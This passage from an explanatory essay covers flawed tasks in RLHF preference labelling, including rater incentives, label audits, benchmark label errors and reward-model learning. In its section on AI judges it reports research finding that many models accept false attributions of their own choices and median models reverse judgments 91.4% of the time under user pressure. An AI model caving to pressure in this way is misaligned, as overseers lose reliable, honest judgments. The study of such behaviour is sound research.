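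The guidelines settle most versions of the England question.

| Responses on the screen | What the rater should do |
| --- | --- |
| A and C | Prefer C by the largest margin, because it is entirely correct and A contains a major mistake |
| A and B | Choose "Neither response is valid", because neither gives a correct answer |
| A and a reply explaining that the model's knowledge ends in May 2023, before the tournament | Prefer the explanation, which loses no points for being out of date |

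The rule about the box is less clear. Response A plainly answers the most natural reading of the question, so a literal-minded rater would leave the box empty. But A misleads the user, which is a reason to tick the box. Wang and colleagues probably wanted to stop raters from penalising a response for ignoring a typo or an ambiguity that would confuse nobody. If so, raters should tick the box for A, but they have to work that out for themselves.

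Another conflict arises if the model wrote earlier in the conversation that England won. Response C would then contradict that reply, and raters are supposed to mark down such contradictions under "coherence". Raters should still prefer C, because the guidelines rank correctness above coherence, but they may have to tick "Contains contradiction(s)" for the only true response.

The guidelines also treat missing files and false premises differently for no obvious reason. A response pointing out that no file is attached is as useful as one pointing out that England lost. But flagging a missing file ends the task whatever the responses contain, so the dataset gains no pair in which "I can't see a file" beats an invented summary. Elsewhere, the guidelines state that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question.

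The instruction about nonsensical conversations exists because Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the earlier turns with new ones from other models, so a user's next message could refer to something that was no longer there. They inspected about a hundred of these conversations and found the problem rare. They also thought that a few odd conversations might help train models to cope with ambiguous questions and users' mistakes.

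That reasoning would work for most bad prompts. Raters could ask whether a good response to the prompt is possible, and then whether either response comes close. With the England prompt or the missing file, they would keep the comparison if one response handles the problem and reject it if neither does.

### Changing the answers people give

Raters may keep choosing in their own way even when the rules are clear. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025; since revised) tested three ways to bring people's choices closer to a rule the developer has in mind. Participants compared short routes that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. They first learned that most moves lost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50.

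The researchers tried to get people to compare routes using one of two rules. Under the total-score rule, the better route earns more points, while under the regret rule, it falls less far short of the best possible driving. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can be better by total score but worse by regret.

In one experiment, the researchers showed people each path's score or regret without telling them to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate the number themselves, with practice and feedback, and also adapted the question. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that reflected "better decision-making".

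| Change | People per group | Choices matching the total-score rule, control → changed | Choices matching the regret rule, control → changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the scores had a large effect, but a labelling project can't do this because it would already need to know the right scores. Training is more practical and worked nearly as well for the total-score rule. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but it helped only with that rule. In a follow-up where the vehicle moved partly at random, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards the regret rule instead. A developer who replaces "Which response is better?" with "Which response is more accurate?"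 should therefore test how raters respond to the new question.

The groups that received training or a new question were very small. The significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 choices as independent, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, so the percentages describe people who had understood the scoring.

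Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded every "can't tell" answer, which is the study's main limitation as evidence about flawed tasks. The rewording experiment had only 37 such answers out of 1,350. The study shows that a developer can influence which option people choose, but not whether similar training would make them more willing to reject both.

### Teaching the designer's assumptions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how people express their underlying values. This is plausible on a grid where everyone has learned the same scoring. In ordinary preference work, nobody knows the true scores, so a developer can't easily tell whether training has helped raters express their own judgement or replaced it with the developer's.

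In another follow-up, the researchers trained people on the delivery grid and then asked them to judge routes in a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned the total-score rule followed it in 86% of their choices, compared with 60% in the control group. But when asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they averaged only 4.8 on a scale where 7 meant "always". People who had learned the regret rule averaged 6.6, yet followed it no more than the control group did, probably because it was harder to calculate.

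So the total-score group applied a rule they had real doubts about. If a developer trained raters to prefer confident answers, the raters might consistently choose them while privately thinking that many were bad. Their labels would agree with each other and with the guidelines, and the developer could easily mistake this agreement for quality.

The risk is smaller when training covers facts and procedures, such as how to look up a football result or where to find the flag, and larger when it covers contested questions. In the example about Latinos and privilege, the raters disagreed about how to answer a loaded question, and training them all to prefer a blunt correction would hide that disagreement. A developer can reduce the risk by collecting some labels before training and asking raters afterwards which rules they think are wrong.

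### Finding unclear cases before labelling starts

Developers can also ask raters to find the problems in the instructions. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) proposes a three-stage process for this and tests it on image labelling. In the first stage, workers read a short instruction such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the web for images for which the answer is unclear, and give each problem a short name. In the second, the client decides how to label some of these images. In the third, workers label the data with those decisions added to the instructions.

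The workers found ambiguities that the researchers had missed. One submitted a Chihuahua under the name "toy dog", a term for small breeds as well as children's toys. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they realised that he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. A labelling project could likewise mistake a strange-looking flag for spam and penalise a rater who had understood the problem better than the reviewer.

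Workers did better when they could see what others had already found. With that access, 93% of 15 examples were plausible ambiguities, compared with 60% of 15 examples from workers who searched alone.

Clarifying the instructions then improved the labelling. Across six versions of the dog task, average accuracy was 72% with no examples, 78% with randomly chosen examples and 86% with ambiguous images. It reached 89% when the instructions named the ambiguous categories, such as "robot dog", without showing images, and adding images to the names did not help. Workers also applied what the instructions said about one category to similar cases. In one version, they correctly labelled 22% of stuffed toys when they had random examples, but all of them after seeing how to label a robot dog.

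Wolves and foxes, which the client wanted counted as dogs in the same version, were harder. Accuracy on them rose from 15% with random examples to between 44% and 74% with ambiguous ones. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers didn't know enough to tell the species apart, but anyone who mistook a wolf for a dog would have given the answer the client wanted. It seems more likely that workers recognised the wolves and resisted an odd rule.

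Most projects may see smaller gains than these, because the researchers deliberately included some unintuitive rules. With random examples, the majority of nine workers was usually wrong on ambiguous images in two of the six versions, so hiring more workers would not have been a substitute for better instructions.

To adapt the process to preference pairs, a developer could give raters draft guidelines and ask them to find or write comparisons that the guidelines don't settle. A rater might well submit the two false accounts of England's victory. In the image study, the client could label an example only as positive or negative. A preference project would also need a "reject this comparison" option, because otherwise the developer would have to pick A or B and teach raters to do the same.

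### Examples that raters copy

Examples can clarify a rule, but people also imitate them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 72.7% of the examples in the workers' instructions shared one word pattern, and 60.5% of the questions in the finished datasets followed the same pattern. In a dataset about how long events last, all the examples began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions in the test set.

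"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues tested whether the examples contributed to the pattern by asking ten people to write questions with and without them. "How long" questions made up 68% of those written with examples and 38% of those written without. On another task, 32% of questions asked "What is the name" with examples, compared with 8% without. This was a small test on graduate students, but the differences are large and fit the pattern in the 14 datasets.

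Examples may bias preference labels less than they bias question writing, because choosing between two responses leaves less room for imitation, but they could still bias what raters look for. If every false premise in the guidelines concerned a sports result, raters might learn to check who won a match and overlook an invented law or drug. If every example ended in a flag, they might flag prompts like the England one even when response C is on the screen.

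Adding more examples won't necessarily help, since several datasets with many examples showed an even stronger pattern than their instructions did. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by giving each worker a different random sample from a growing pool. The dog experiment suggests that a developer should also name the general problem, such as "Both responses accept something untrue in the question", which covers far more cases than the England example alone.

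### What a flag has to pay

A rater who understands all this may still answer a flawed task because answering is the safer way to earn money. Suppose a project pays $1 for each accepted answer and accepts 98% of answers, so answering earns 98 cents on average. A flag also pays $1, but only if a reviewer agrees that the task is flawed. Flagging therefore earns more than answering only if the chance that the reviewer agrees is above 98%. If that chance is 90%, the rater earns 8 cents less on average by flagging.

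Now suppose the project pays $1.50 for a confirmed flag and $0.50 for a rejected one. A flag then earns 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p on average. This exceeds 0.98 when p is above 0.48, so the same rater gains by flagging. In general, if answering earns a on average, a confirmed flag earns c and a rejected flag earns r, flagging pays when

p > (a − r) / (c − r)

provided that c is larger than r.

| Confirmed flag | Rejected flag | How sure the rater must be |
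| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | $0 | 98% |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | 96% |
| $1.50 | $0 | 65% |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 48% |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | Flagging always pays |

Paying raters something for rejected flags barely helps unless confirmed flags also earn a bonus. Paying the full dollar for every flag is too much, because raters then risk nothing by flagging.

The right threshold depends on how harmful a flawed label is compared with an unnecessary flag. If they are equally harmful, raters should flag a task whenever they are more than 50% sure it is flawed, which is close to what the $1.50 and $0.50 scheme rewards. If a flawed label is three times as harmful, the threshold should be 25%. The project would then need to pay about $2.42 for confirmed flags if it still paid $0.50 for rejected ones.

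This calculation assumes that answering and flagging take equally long, but they rarely do. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, a rater who completed a task had to write a total of 110 to 550 words of justification, while one who flagged it did no rating. Suppose flagging saves five minutes, which the rater can spend on other work at 10 cents a minute. The extra 50 cents makes flagging every task profitable under the $1.50 and $0.50 scheme. If the project stops paying for rejected flags, the threshold returns to 32%. Requiring a short reason for each flag would also reduce the time saved.

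Over-flagging would waste money and damage the dataset. Raters save the most time by flagging long or difficult prompts, so these would disappear first, and the reward model would learn mainly from easy ones. It is unclear how often raters would abuse paid flags in preference work, so a developer should try a scheme on a small batch first.

Another option is to make answering a flawed task less profitable. If reviewers checked every answer and raters earned nothing for answering flawed tasks, a flag worth $1 would pay better than an answer once the rater was about 49% sure the task was flawed, even without a bonus. But this would require far more reviewing, and careful raters would lose pay whenever they missed a flaw.

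In both schemes, p is the chance that the reviewer agrees, which may differ from the chance that the task is flawed. If the reviewer also believes that England won Euro 2024, a rater who flags the error should expect to lose, even if she is certain and correct. Rejected flags can also damage her approval rating, which may matter more to her than 50 cents. A project can leave rejected flags out of the rating and let raters appeal. The firm Translated, which managed NVIDIA's multilingual raters, has an appeals process for bad reviews and ratings. Scale AI, which managed NVIDIA's other raters, offers support staff and moderated discussion channels where raters can ask questions.

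### Pay tied to questions with known answers

A developer can mix in some questions with known answers and base pay on those instead of reviewing every flag. *Double or Nothing* (2014) describes a scheme in which a worker starts with 10 cents and is scored on three known questions. Each correct answer doubles the reward, any wrong answer reduces it to zero, and "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents, and one who gets two right and skips the third earns 40. Answering raises her expected pay only if she has more than a 50% chance of being right.

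A preference pair usually has only two possible answers, so a rater's best guess is at least 50% likely to be right. Doubling her reward for a correct answer and cutting it to zero for a wrong one therefore gives her no reason to skip. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) gives the general rule. If a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T and a wrong one reduces it to zero, workers should skip whenever their confidence is below T. If T is 75%, each correct answer raises the reward by a third, and a rater who is only guessing between two chemistry answers does better to skip.

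In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that can't see how much effort a preference rater makes. The company includes questions with known answers in her work and pays her a base wage, plus a bonus if her responses to those questions pass a test. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred such questions, which should have clear answers and look like her ordinary work.

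In the model, a rater who expects to pass the test comfortably can reduce her effort until she only just passes, which makes the result less certain. If her effort were fixed, adding questions would quickly make the result almost certain. Because she can adjust it, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of known questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by only a little more than half.

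Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific. Some of the questions with known answers were ordinary-looking preference pairs, and others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking pairs were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. This result helps a company decide whom to reward, but it doesn't show how much a bonus improves anyone's work.

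The method could punish raters for rejecting flawed tasks. Its model allows only two labels, a preference for one response or the other. To find clear questions, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model and select the pairs for which its predictions are most confident. On most of the datasets they tested, these predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the selected pairs. But if raters have consistently preferred lively falsehoods, a reward model could predict with high confidence that B beats A. The England comparison would then become a test question with B as the correct answer, and a rater who refused to choose would lose her bonus.

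Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the selected questions, and those experts should check the task as well as the answer. The developer also needs some test questions for which flagging is known to be correct. It can use the England prompt in two questions, one with responses A and B and one with A and C. A rater who never flags will fail the first, and a rater who flags every odd prompt will fail the second.

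## Auditing labels for flawed tasks

Raters will accept some flawed tasks even when they know how to flag them and lose no money by doing so. The labels alone don't show how many, because an accepted flawed task leaves the same record as a sound one. A developer can estimate the number, and find some of the flawed tasks, with a six-step audit.

| Step | Flaws it can find | Flaws it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
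| 1. Mix in seeded invalid items | The kinds of flaw that raters accept, and how often | Any kind the auditor didn't think to seed |
| 2. Repeat items after some days | Tasks on which raters guess, often because they don't know the subject | A false premise that leads raters to the same choice each time |
| 3. Reword items | Unclear prompts and criteria | A fault that survives the rewording |
| 4. Reverse the display order | Pairs that raters can't tell apart, and forms that save the wrong side | Two bad responses of which raters reliably prefer one |
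| 5. Read justifications | Reasons that contradict the stored answer or apply the wrong criterion | Flaws the rater never noticed or didn't mention |
| 6. Send suspect items to reviewers who did not write the task | False premises, missing information and pairs with no valid response | Mistakes that reviewers share with raters, and flawed tasks that no earlier step picked out |

The first step measures how often raters miss flaws. The next four are fairly cheap ways to find suspicious items, so that the expensive reviewers in the sixth step can concentrate on them.

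### Estimating how many tasks are flawed

A seeded invalid item is a task that the auditor makes flawed on purpose and mixes into ordinary work. The England prompt with responses A and B could serve as one. To learn how often raters flag sound tasks by mistake, the auditor also includes tasks that careful reviewers have confirmed to be sound.

Suppose raters flag 60 of 200 seeded invalid items, a detection rate of 30% with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. They also wrongly flag 2% of sound tasks. They flag 4% of live items, the ordinary tasks that nobody has checked.

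Those live flags are a mixture of correct and mistaken ones. If p is the share of live items that are flawed, d the detection rate and w the rate of wrong flags, then

share flagged = d·p + w·(1 − p)

and so

p = (share flagged − w) / (d − w) = (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) ≈ 0.07

About 7% of live tasks are flawed, nearly twice the share that raters flag. In a batch of 10,000, about 714 tasks are flawed, and raters flag 214 of them and accept the other 500. They also flag 186 sound tasks, so almost half of their flags are mistaken.

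The uncertainty in the detection rate puts the estimate between about 6% and 9%. The rate of wrong flags matters more. The estimate would rise to 10% if that rate were 1% instead of 2%, and fall to zero if it were 4%. An auditor who measured the 2% on 200 sound tasks would have an interval of about 1% to 5%, which is too wide to show that any live items are flawed. With 2,000 sound tasks, the interval would narrow to 1.5% to 2.7%, and the estimate would stay between about 5% and 9%. The audit therefore needs many more sound items than seeded invalid ones.

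The calculation also assumes that raters notice seeded flaws as often as real ones. That assumption would fail if the auditor seeded responses written for a different prompt, which raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked down more than 97% of the time. If raters flagged 97% of the seeded items, the auditor would estimate from the same 4% flag rate on live items that only 2% of them are flawed. But if real flaws are subtler and raters notice only 15% of them, the true share is about 15%.

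The best seeded items are therefore variants of flawed tasks that reviewers have already found in the same project. Even these overrepresent flaws that people can find. The auditor can check the assumption by having reviewers examine a random sample of live items, including ones that nobody flagged. If the estimate is 7%, a sample of 400 should contain about 28 flawed tasks. If the reviewers find 60, the seeded flaws were too easy to spot.

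Each rate must also count flags the same way. If three raters see every live item and one flag is enough, raters who each have a 30% chance of detecting a flaw have a 66% chance of detecting it between them, provided that they notice flaws independently. Seeded items should then go to three raters too.

### Repeating, rewording and reversing

An auditor can look for unstable answers among the live items by asking raters some of the questions again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for data suited to this check and found that most existing preference datasets don't allow it, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. They argue that repeating even a small set of items would help, although nobody yet knows the minimum number needed.

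Auditors should give some comparisons to the same rater again some days later, with her first choice hidden. A rater who guesses which of two chemistry answers is better will reverse her choice about half the time. If raters reverse 20 of 100 repeated choices, they may have guessed on up to about 40. The number could be lower, because people also change their minds about sound comparisons.

Rewording a prompt tests whether raters' answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. The auditor must check that the two versions ask the same thing. She can also reword a prompt to make a false premise more prominent, for instance "England won Euro 2024. How did they do it?" If raters flag this version but accept the original, they probably knew the result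 and overlooked the mistake in the original.

Reversing the display order shows whether raters favour a position. Wang and colleagues found that raters for HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from pairs where one response was only "slightly better". Raters may have favoured whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness scores also tended to be higher for the second response, but position could have affected those too. Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters chosen at random, would distinguish these explanations.

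None of the three steps would flag the England comparison if raters reliably prefer the livelier response. When raters consistently apply a different criterion, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing them about how they understand the item, or testing statistically whether groups interpret it differently.

### Comparing reasons with records

Raters' written justifications can reveal problems that the stored labels don't show. A rater who writes that B "explains England's win in more detail" has evidently accepted the premise, but if she writes only that B is clearer, the auditor can't tell whether she accepted it. A sensible reason doesn't show that the task is sound either, since raters in Wu's swap experiment gave sensible reasons for choices they had never made. The auditor should look mainly for reasons that contradict the stored answer.

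This kind of contradiction revealed the scoring bug in UltraFeedback, when Argilla's staff found harsh critiques from GPT-4 stored beside top scores. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a GitHub report, attributes the mismatch to a bug that turned the lowest scores, 1 or less, into high ones such as 10.

The number of examples affected is less clear. Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, whereas Wu reports that using the corrected ratings changes the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. These figures probably measure different things. Argilla replaced the faulty overall score with separate ratings for several qualities, so some preferences may have changed because of the new scoring method rather than the bug.

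Rater training would not have prevented this error. An auditor could have caught it with a seeded item, but only if she had followed the item into the finished dataset. She could have submitted a response that clearly deserved a 1, then checked that the training file contained a 1 for it.

### Reviewing the suspects by hand

Someone who writes a prompt knows what they meant and may not notice that it leaves something out. Someone else should therefore review suspect items, and should judge whether the task makes sense before seeing the raters' choices.

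The largest recent audit of this kind covered scanned documents rather than preferences. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a manual review of all 400,000 labels in a dataset of pages from tobacco-industry litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release had not defined the categories, so the auditors first wrote criteria for them. Seven volunteer undergraduates then reviewed the pages over about two years, marking each label "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure", and a sample of the "yes" answers.

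The audit found errors in roughly one label in ten. About half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories. These pages resemble flawed comparisons because the labeller had no correct answer to choose.

A preference project can estimate its error rate with much less work by reviewing a sample. An earlier sample of 16,000 training pages put the rate at 9.8%, including pages with more than one valid label, and the full review of the training set put it at 10.45%. Larson and Leach suggest that the sample missed some errors because some patterns are visible only across many pages, such as press releases appearing in two different categories. Reviewers of preference data should likewise see similar tasks together, so that they notice when raters treat the same kind of false premise differently.

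### High agreement after filtering

Developers often cite agreement between raters as evidence of good labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted κ started at 0.489, only a moderate level. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues discarded outlying grades and the 10% of pairs where even the closest three grades were too far apart. For example, if four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three grades still ranged from −1 to 3, so they discarded the pair. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to 0 raised κ further, to 0.878.

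Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 because the team had removed disagreements, not because the raters had become better at judging. Removing disagreements is a reasonable way to avoid training on uncertain preferences, and the reward model trained on the data led a public ranking in October 2024. But we can't tell from the higher agreement whether the tasks were sound.

This kind of filtering can even hide a correct objection. The team excluded every "Neither response is valid" answer. Suppose four raters see the England comparison, three choose B as "better", and the fourth rejects both responses. Excluding the fourth answer removes the only correct judgment and leaves three grades that agree perfectly.

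### Errors that follow a pattern

Another common check, called confident learning, is to train a model on the labels and then look for labels to which the model assigns a low probability. It works well when errors are rare and scattered. Larson and Leach tested it with eleven models on 40,000 pages from the manual review. Depending on the model, it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong or doubtful labels. It estimated that 2% to 6% of labels were wrong, while the reviewers had found 11.8%. Only about half of the labels it flagged were wrong.

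Larson and Leach attribute the poor result to the pattern of the errors. Of the pages that reviewers moved out of the "letter" category, 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters learns to classify memos as letters, so it doesn't flag the next mislabelled memo. The most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share of errors, perhaps because it had learned the faulty conventions best.

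The dataset also contains several hundred scans of a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The page has nothing to classify, but most of the scans are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 with other labels.

Some of these errors depend on definitions that the auditors wrote years after the release, and the auditors admit that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear. The placeholder page doesn't have this problem and is also the better parallel for preference data. If raters regularly choose the livelier of two falsehoods, a reward model trained on their labels will score the livelier one well above the other, and the label will pass a check based on that model.

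### Patterns in many models' answers

Comparing the answers of many models avoids relying on a single model trained on the suspect labels. Truong and colleagues assume that a benchmark measures one ability, so models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly too. If models that answer a question correctly tend to do worse on the others, that question's official answer may be wrong, or its wording may mislead the better models.

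Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks ranked this way. In the best result, 84% of the questions reviewed were faulty, but that figure covers only the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show what share of all faults the method found. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three versions of the method caught different faults, and none caught them all. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a different ability from the rest.

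Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a related method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of them tests for reward models and AI judges. Item response theory comes from educational testing. For each item, it describes how the chance of giving the official answer changes with a model's ability θ:

P(official answer) = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

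Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, c is the chance that a very weak model gives the official answer, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They added the item to the list if the second fit was better, which meant that stronger models were less likely to give the official answer.

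The list contained 874 items. Among the top 200, excluding those where either answer was defensible, 95% had wrong labels. Across the whole list, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the items not on it. GPT-5.4, an AI model, judged the labels for these figures after reading arguments for and against each one. Land and Bikel checked the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted debatable labels too readily.

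A project can get most of the benefit with less mathematics. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the official answer gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The number of models matters more than the mathematics. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with about half of them, 85% with 15, and 71% with seven.

Many of the errors were in RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Its hardest items pair a short response that is supposed to be correct with a longer one that contains a planted mistake. In the hard chat section, 32% of the items analysed went on the list, often because the short response was useless. For a prompt requesting a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the "better" response only restated the request in a sentence, while the other contained working code.

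A few items had false premises:

- To the question why brown rice cannot speak correct English, the officially better response invented a piece of hip-hop slang. The other response called the question nonsensical.
- To the question why white clouds should not be allowed near schools, the officially better response talked about school safety in China. The other pointed out that clouds are harmless.
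- To a request for Princess Mononoke's tax records, both responses refused for reasons of privacy. Neither mentioned that she is a fictional character.

In the first two comparisons, the official label penalises a reward model for preferring the correction. In the third, as in the England comparison, both responses accept the flawed premise, so no label can reward noticing the flaw.

A reward model can also score well on a test by matching the test's wrong labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the tests or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they could not inspect the data.

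Applied to preference data, this method would treat the raters' choice as the official answer and look for pairs where strong models disagree with it. But people may have good reasons to prefer a response that models don't. In some of the debatable RM-Bench items, both responses reached the right answer and differed only in formatting, and the models favoured the one with typeset mathematics. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as candidates for review and don't recommend relabelling them automatically.

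And if most models share the raters' taste for B, the England comparison never reaches the list.

### Whether AI judges can replace reviewers

AI models already help to select suspect items, so a developer might also let them make the final decision. Wu tested how well fifteen models from eight providers hold to their own judgements. Each model compared 200 preference pairs and explained its choices. In one condition, the next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked for reasons. In another, the message reported the choice correctly but added that the user thought the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.

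Nine models almost never accepted the false attribution. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu removed the explanation from the first answer, leaving only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Those models had apparently been checking the claim against their own earlier text rather than judging the responses again. Six models resisted the false attribution with or without an explanation.

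Social pressure was far more effective. Of the thirteen models that Wu tested correctly in this condition, the median model changed its judgment 91.4% of the time. Changing a judgment can be reasonable when two responses are close, but a reviewer who nearly always adopts the client's opinion is of little use in an audit. A developer can reduce the risk by asking an AI judge about each task in a fresh conversation that omits the raters' choice and any opinion of it.

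Wu's experiment doesn't show whether AI judges reject flawed tasks, because Wu never asked them to. It also included small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini. Truong and colleagues got more encouraging results when they had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions. 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid really were. However, most of the faults were easy to recognise, such as a grading program accepting "$7" but not "$7.00".

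Land and Bikel's newer study tested six reward models, which only give scores, and 108 generative models, which could choose a response or answer "tie". On one mathematics item with two correct solutions, 100 of the 108 generative models answered "tie". On the question about white clouds, all 108 preferred the response that corrected the premise. But the form had no option to reject both responses as invalid, so the study doesn't show how often these models would have rejected the England comparison.

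A developer can test an AI judge by giving it the same seeded invalid items and sound tasks as the human raters. Suppose it catches 80% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. In a batch of 10,000 where 7% are flawed, it would flag about 1,025 tasks, of which 560 are flawed. Human reviewers would then have about a tenth as many tasks to read. The judge would still miss 140 flawed tasks, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the tasks it passed.

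## What a reward model learns from flawed comparisons

Some flawed comparisons get past both the raters and the audit and end up in the training data. Their effect depends mostly on whether the raters' mistakes are random or consistently favour one kind of response. Random guesses shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores but usually leave the responses in the right order. But if raters tend to prefer the same kind of bad response, the reward model can score that kind above good ones, and the next stage of training turns a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour.

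### What one comparison changes

Training fits the scores by reducing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the stored choices. If d is the current difference r_chosen − r_rejected, each training step raises the chosen response's score in proportion to 1 − σ(d) and lowers the rejected response's score equally. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 0.05 when it leads by three.

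Suppose raters see only the two responses that say England won Euro 2024, and 80% of them choose the lively B over the plain A. The pushes in the two directions cancel out when the Bradley–Terry formula also gives B an 80% chance, which happens when B leads by

log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

using natural logarithms. Scores of 1.39 for B and 0 for A fit these choices perfectly, and so do 101.39 and 100, or −98.61 and −100. Training on this pair therefore can't record that both responses are bad. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about the loss in general: it concerns which of two responses to a prompt should score higher, and leaves open whether either is good in absolute terms.

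This can do harm because the language model can also write C, the correction. Whether later training makes corrections more common depends on how the reward model scores C relative to A and B, and the comparison between A and B contains no direct information about that.

### Where the missing response gets its score

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward models with the public chatbot ranking, which also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. The ranking had more than 26,000 comparisons on average for each of its 130 models, enough to estimate a separate score for every model. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so a dataset of N responses has about N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N. Reward models can work with fewer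 comparisons because they predict scores from features of the text, which also lets them score responses that nobody has compared.

A toy reward model with only two features shows what this means for C.

| Response | Lively | Corrects the premise | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | v |
| C | 0 | 1 | c |

Training adjusts the weights v and c. Each step changes a weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ on its feature. A and B don't differ on correction, so comparing them never changes c. Training therefore fits the preference for B by changing only v, which settles at 1.39 if no other data affect it. C then outscores B only if c is above 1.39.

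The model has to learn c from other prompts, where a correction competed with a response that accepted a falsehood. If the two were equally lively, raters would have to choose the correction more than 80% of the time to push c that high. The flawed comparison can therefore reduce C's chances even though raters were never shown C. A real reward model has a huge number of features that nobody picked by hand, and it might learn that liveliness matters in match reports but not in medical answers. The harm could then be smaller than in the toy version, or limited to fewer kinds of prompts.

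The corrections in the rest of the data also have to be of the right kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. A reward model trained on easy corrections could give high scores to any sentence of the form "X did not happen". It would then also reward a response that denies a true premise, such as one telling a user that Spain did not win Euro 2024.

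### Random error and systematic error

Now suppose the form shows B and C, and careful raters choose C 80% of the time. The fitted gap is 1.39 in C's favour. If a fault then flips 20% of the labels at random, the share of stored labels that favour C becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the gap shrinks to log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. C still leads. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels moves the result towards 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the lead changes sides only if the fault flips more than half of them.

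A rater who guesses on 40% of these pairs reverses her answer on about half of them, which has the same effect as flipping 20% of her labels. This random error only partly averages out over many labels. The responses keep their order, but more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the reduced reward gap of 0.75, not restore the original 1.39.

Systematic error can reverse the order. Suppose that 57% of the raters believe England won and choose B 90% of the time, while the others know the result and choose C 80% of the time. B then wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in the wrong direction. At these rates, B wins most comparisons once more than about 43% of the raters have the fact wrong.

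*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same arithmetic to raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing a response has shifted by δ, the overall share of labels favouring that response moves by f × δ. For example, if f is a fifth and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% share becomes 53% and the score gap moves by 0.12. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured such a shift in preference work.

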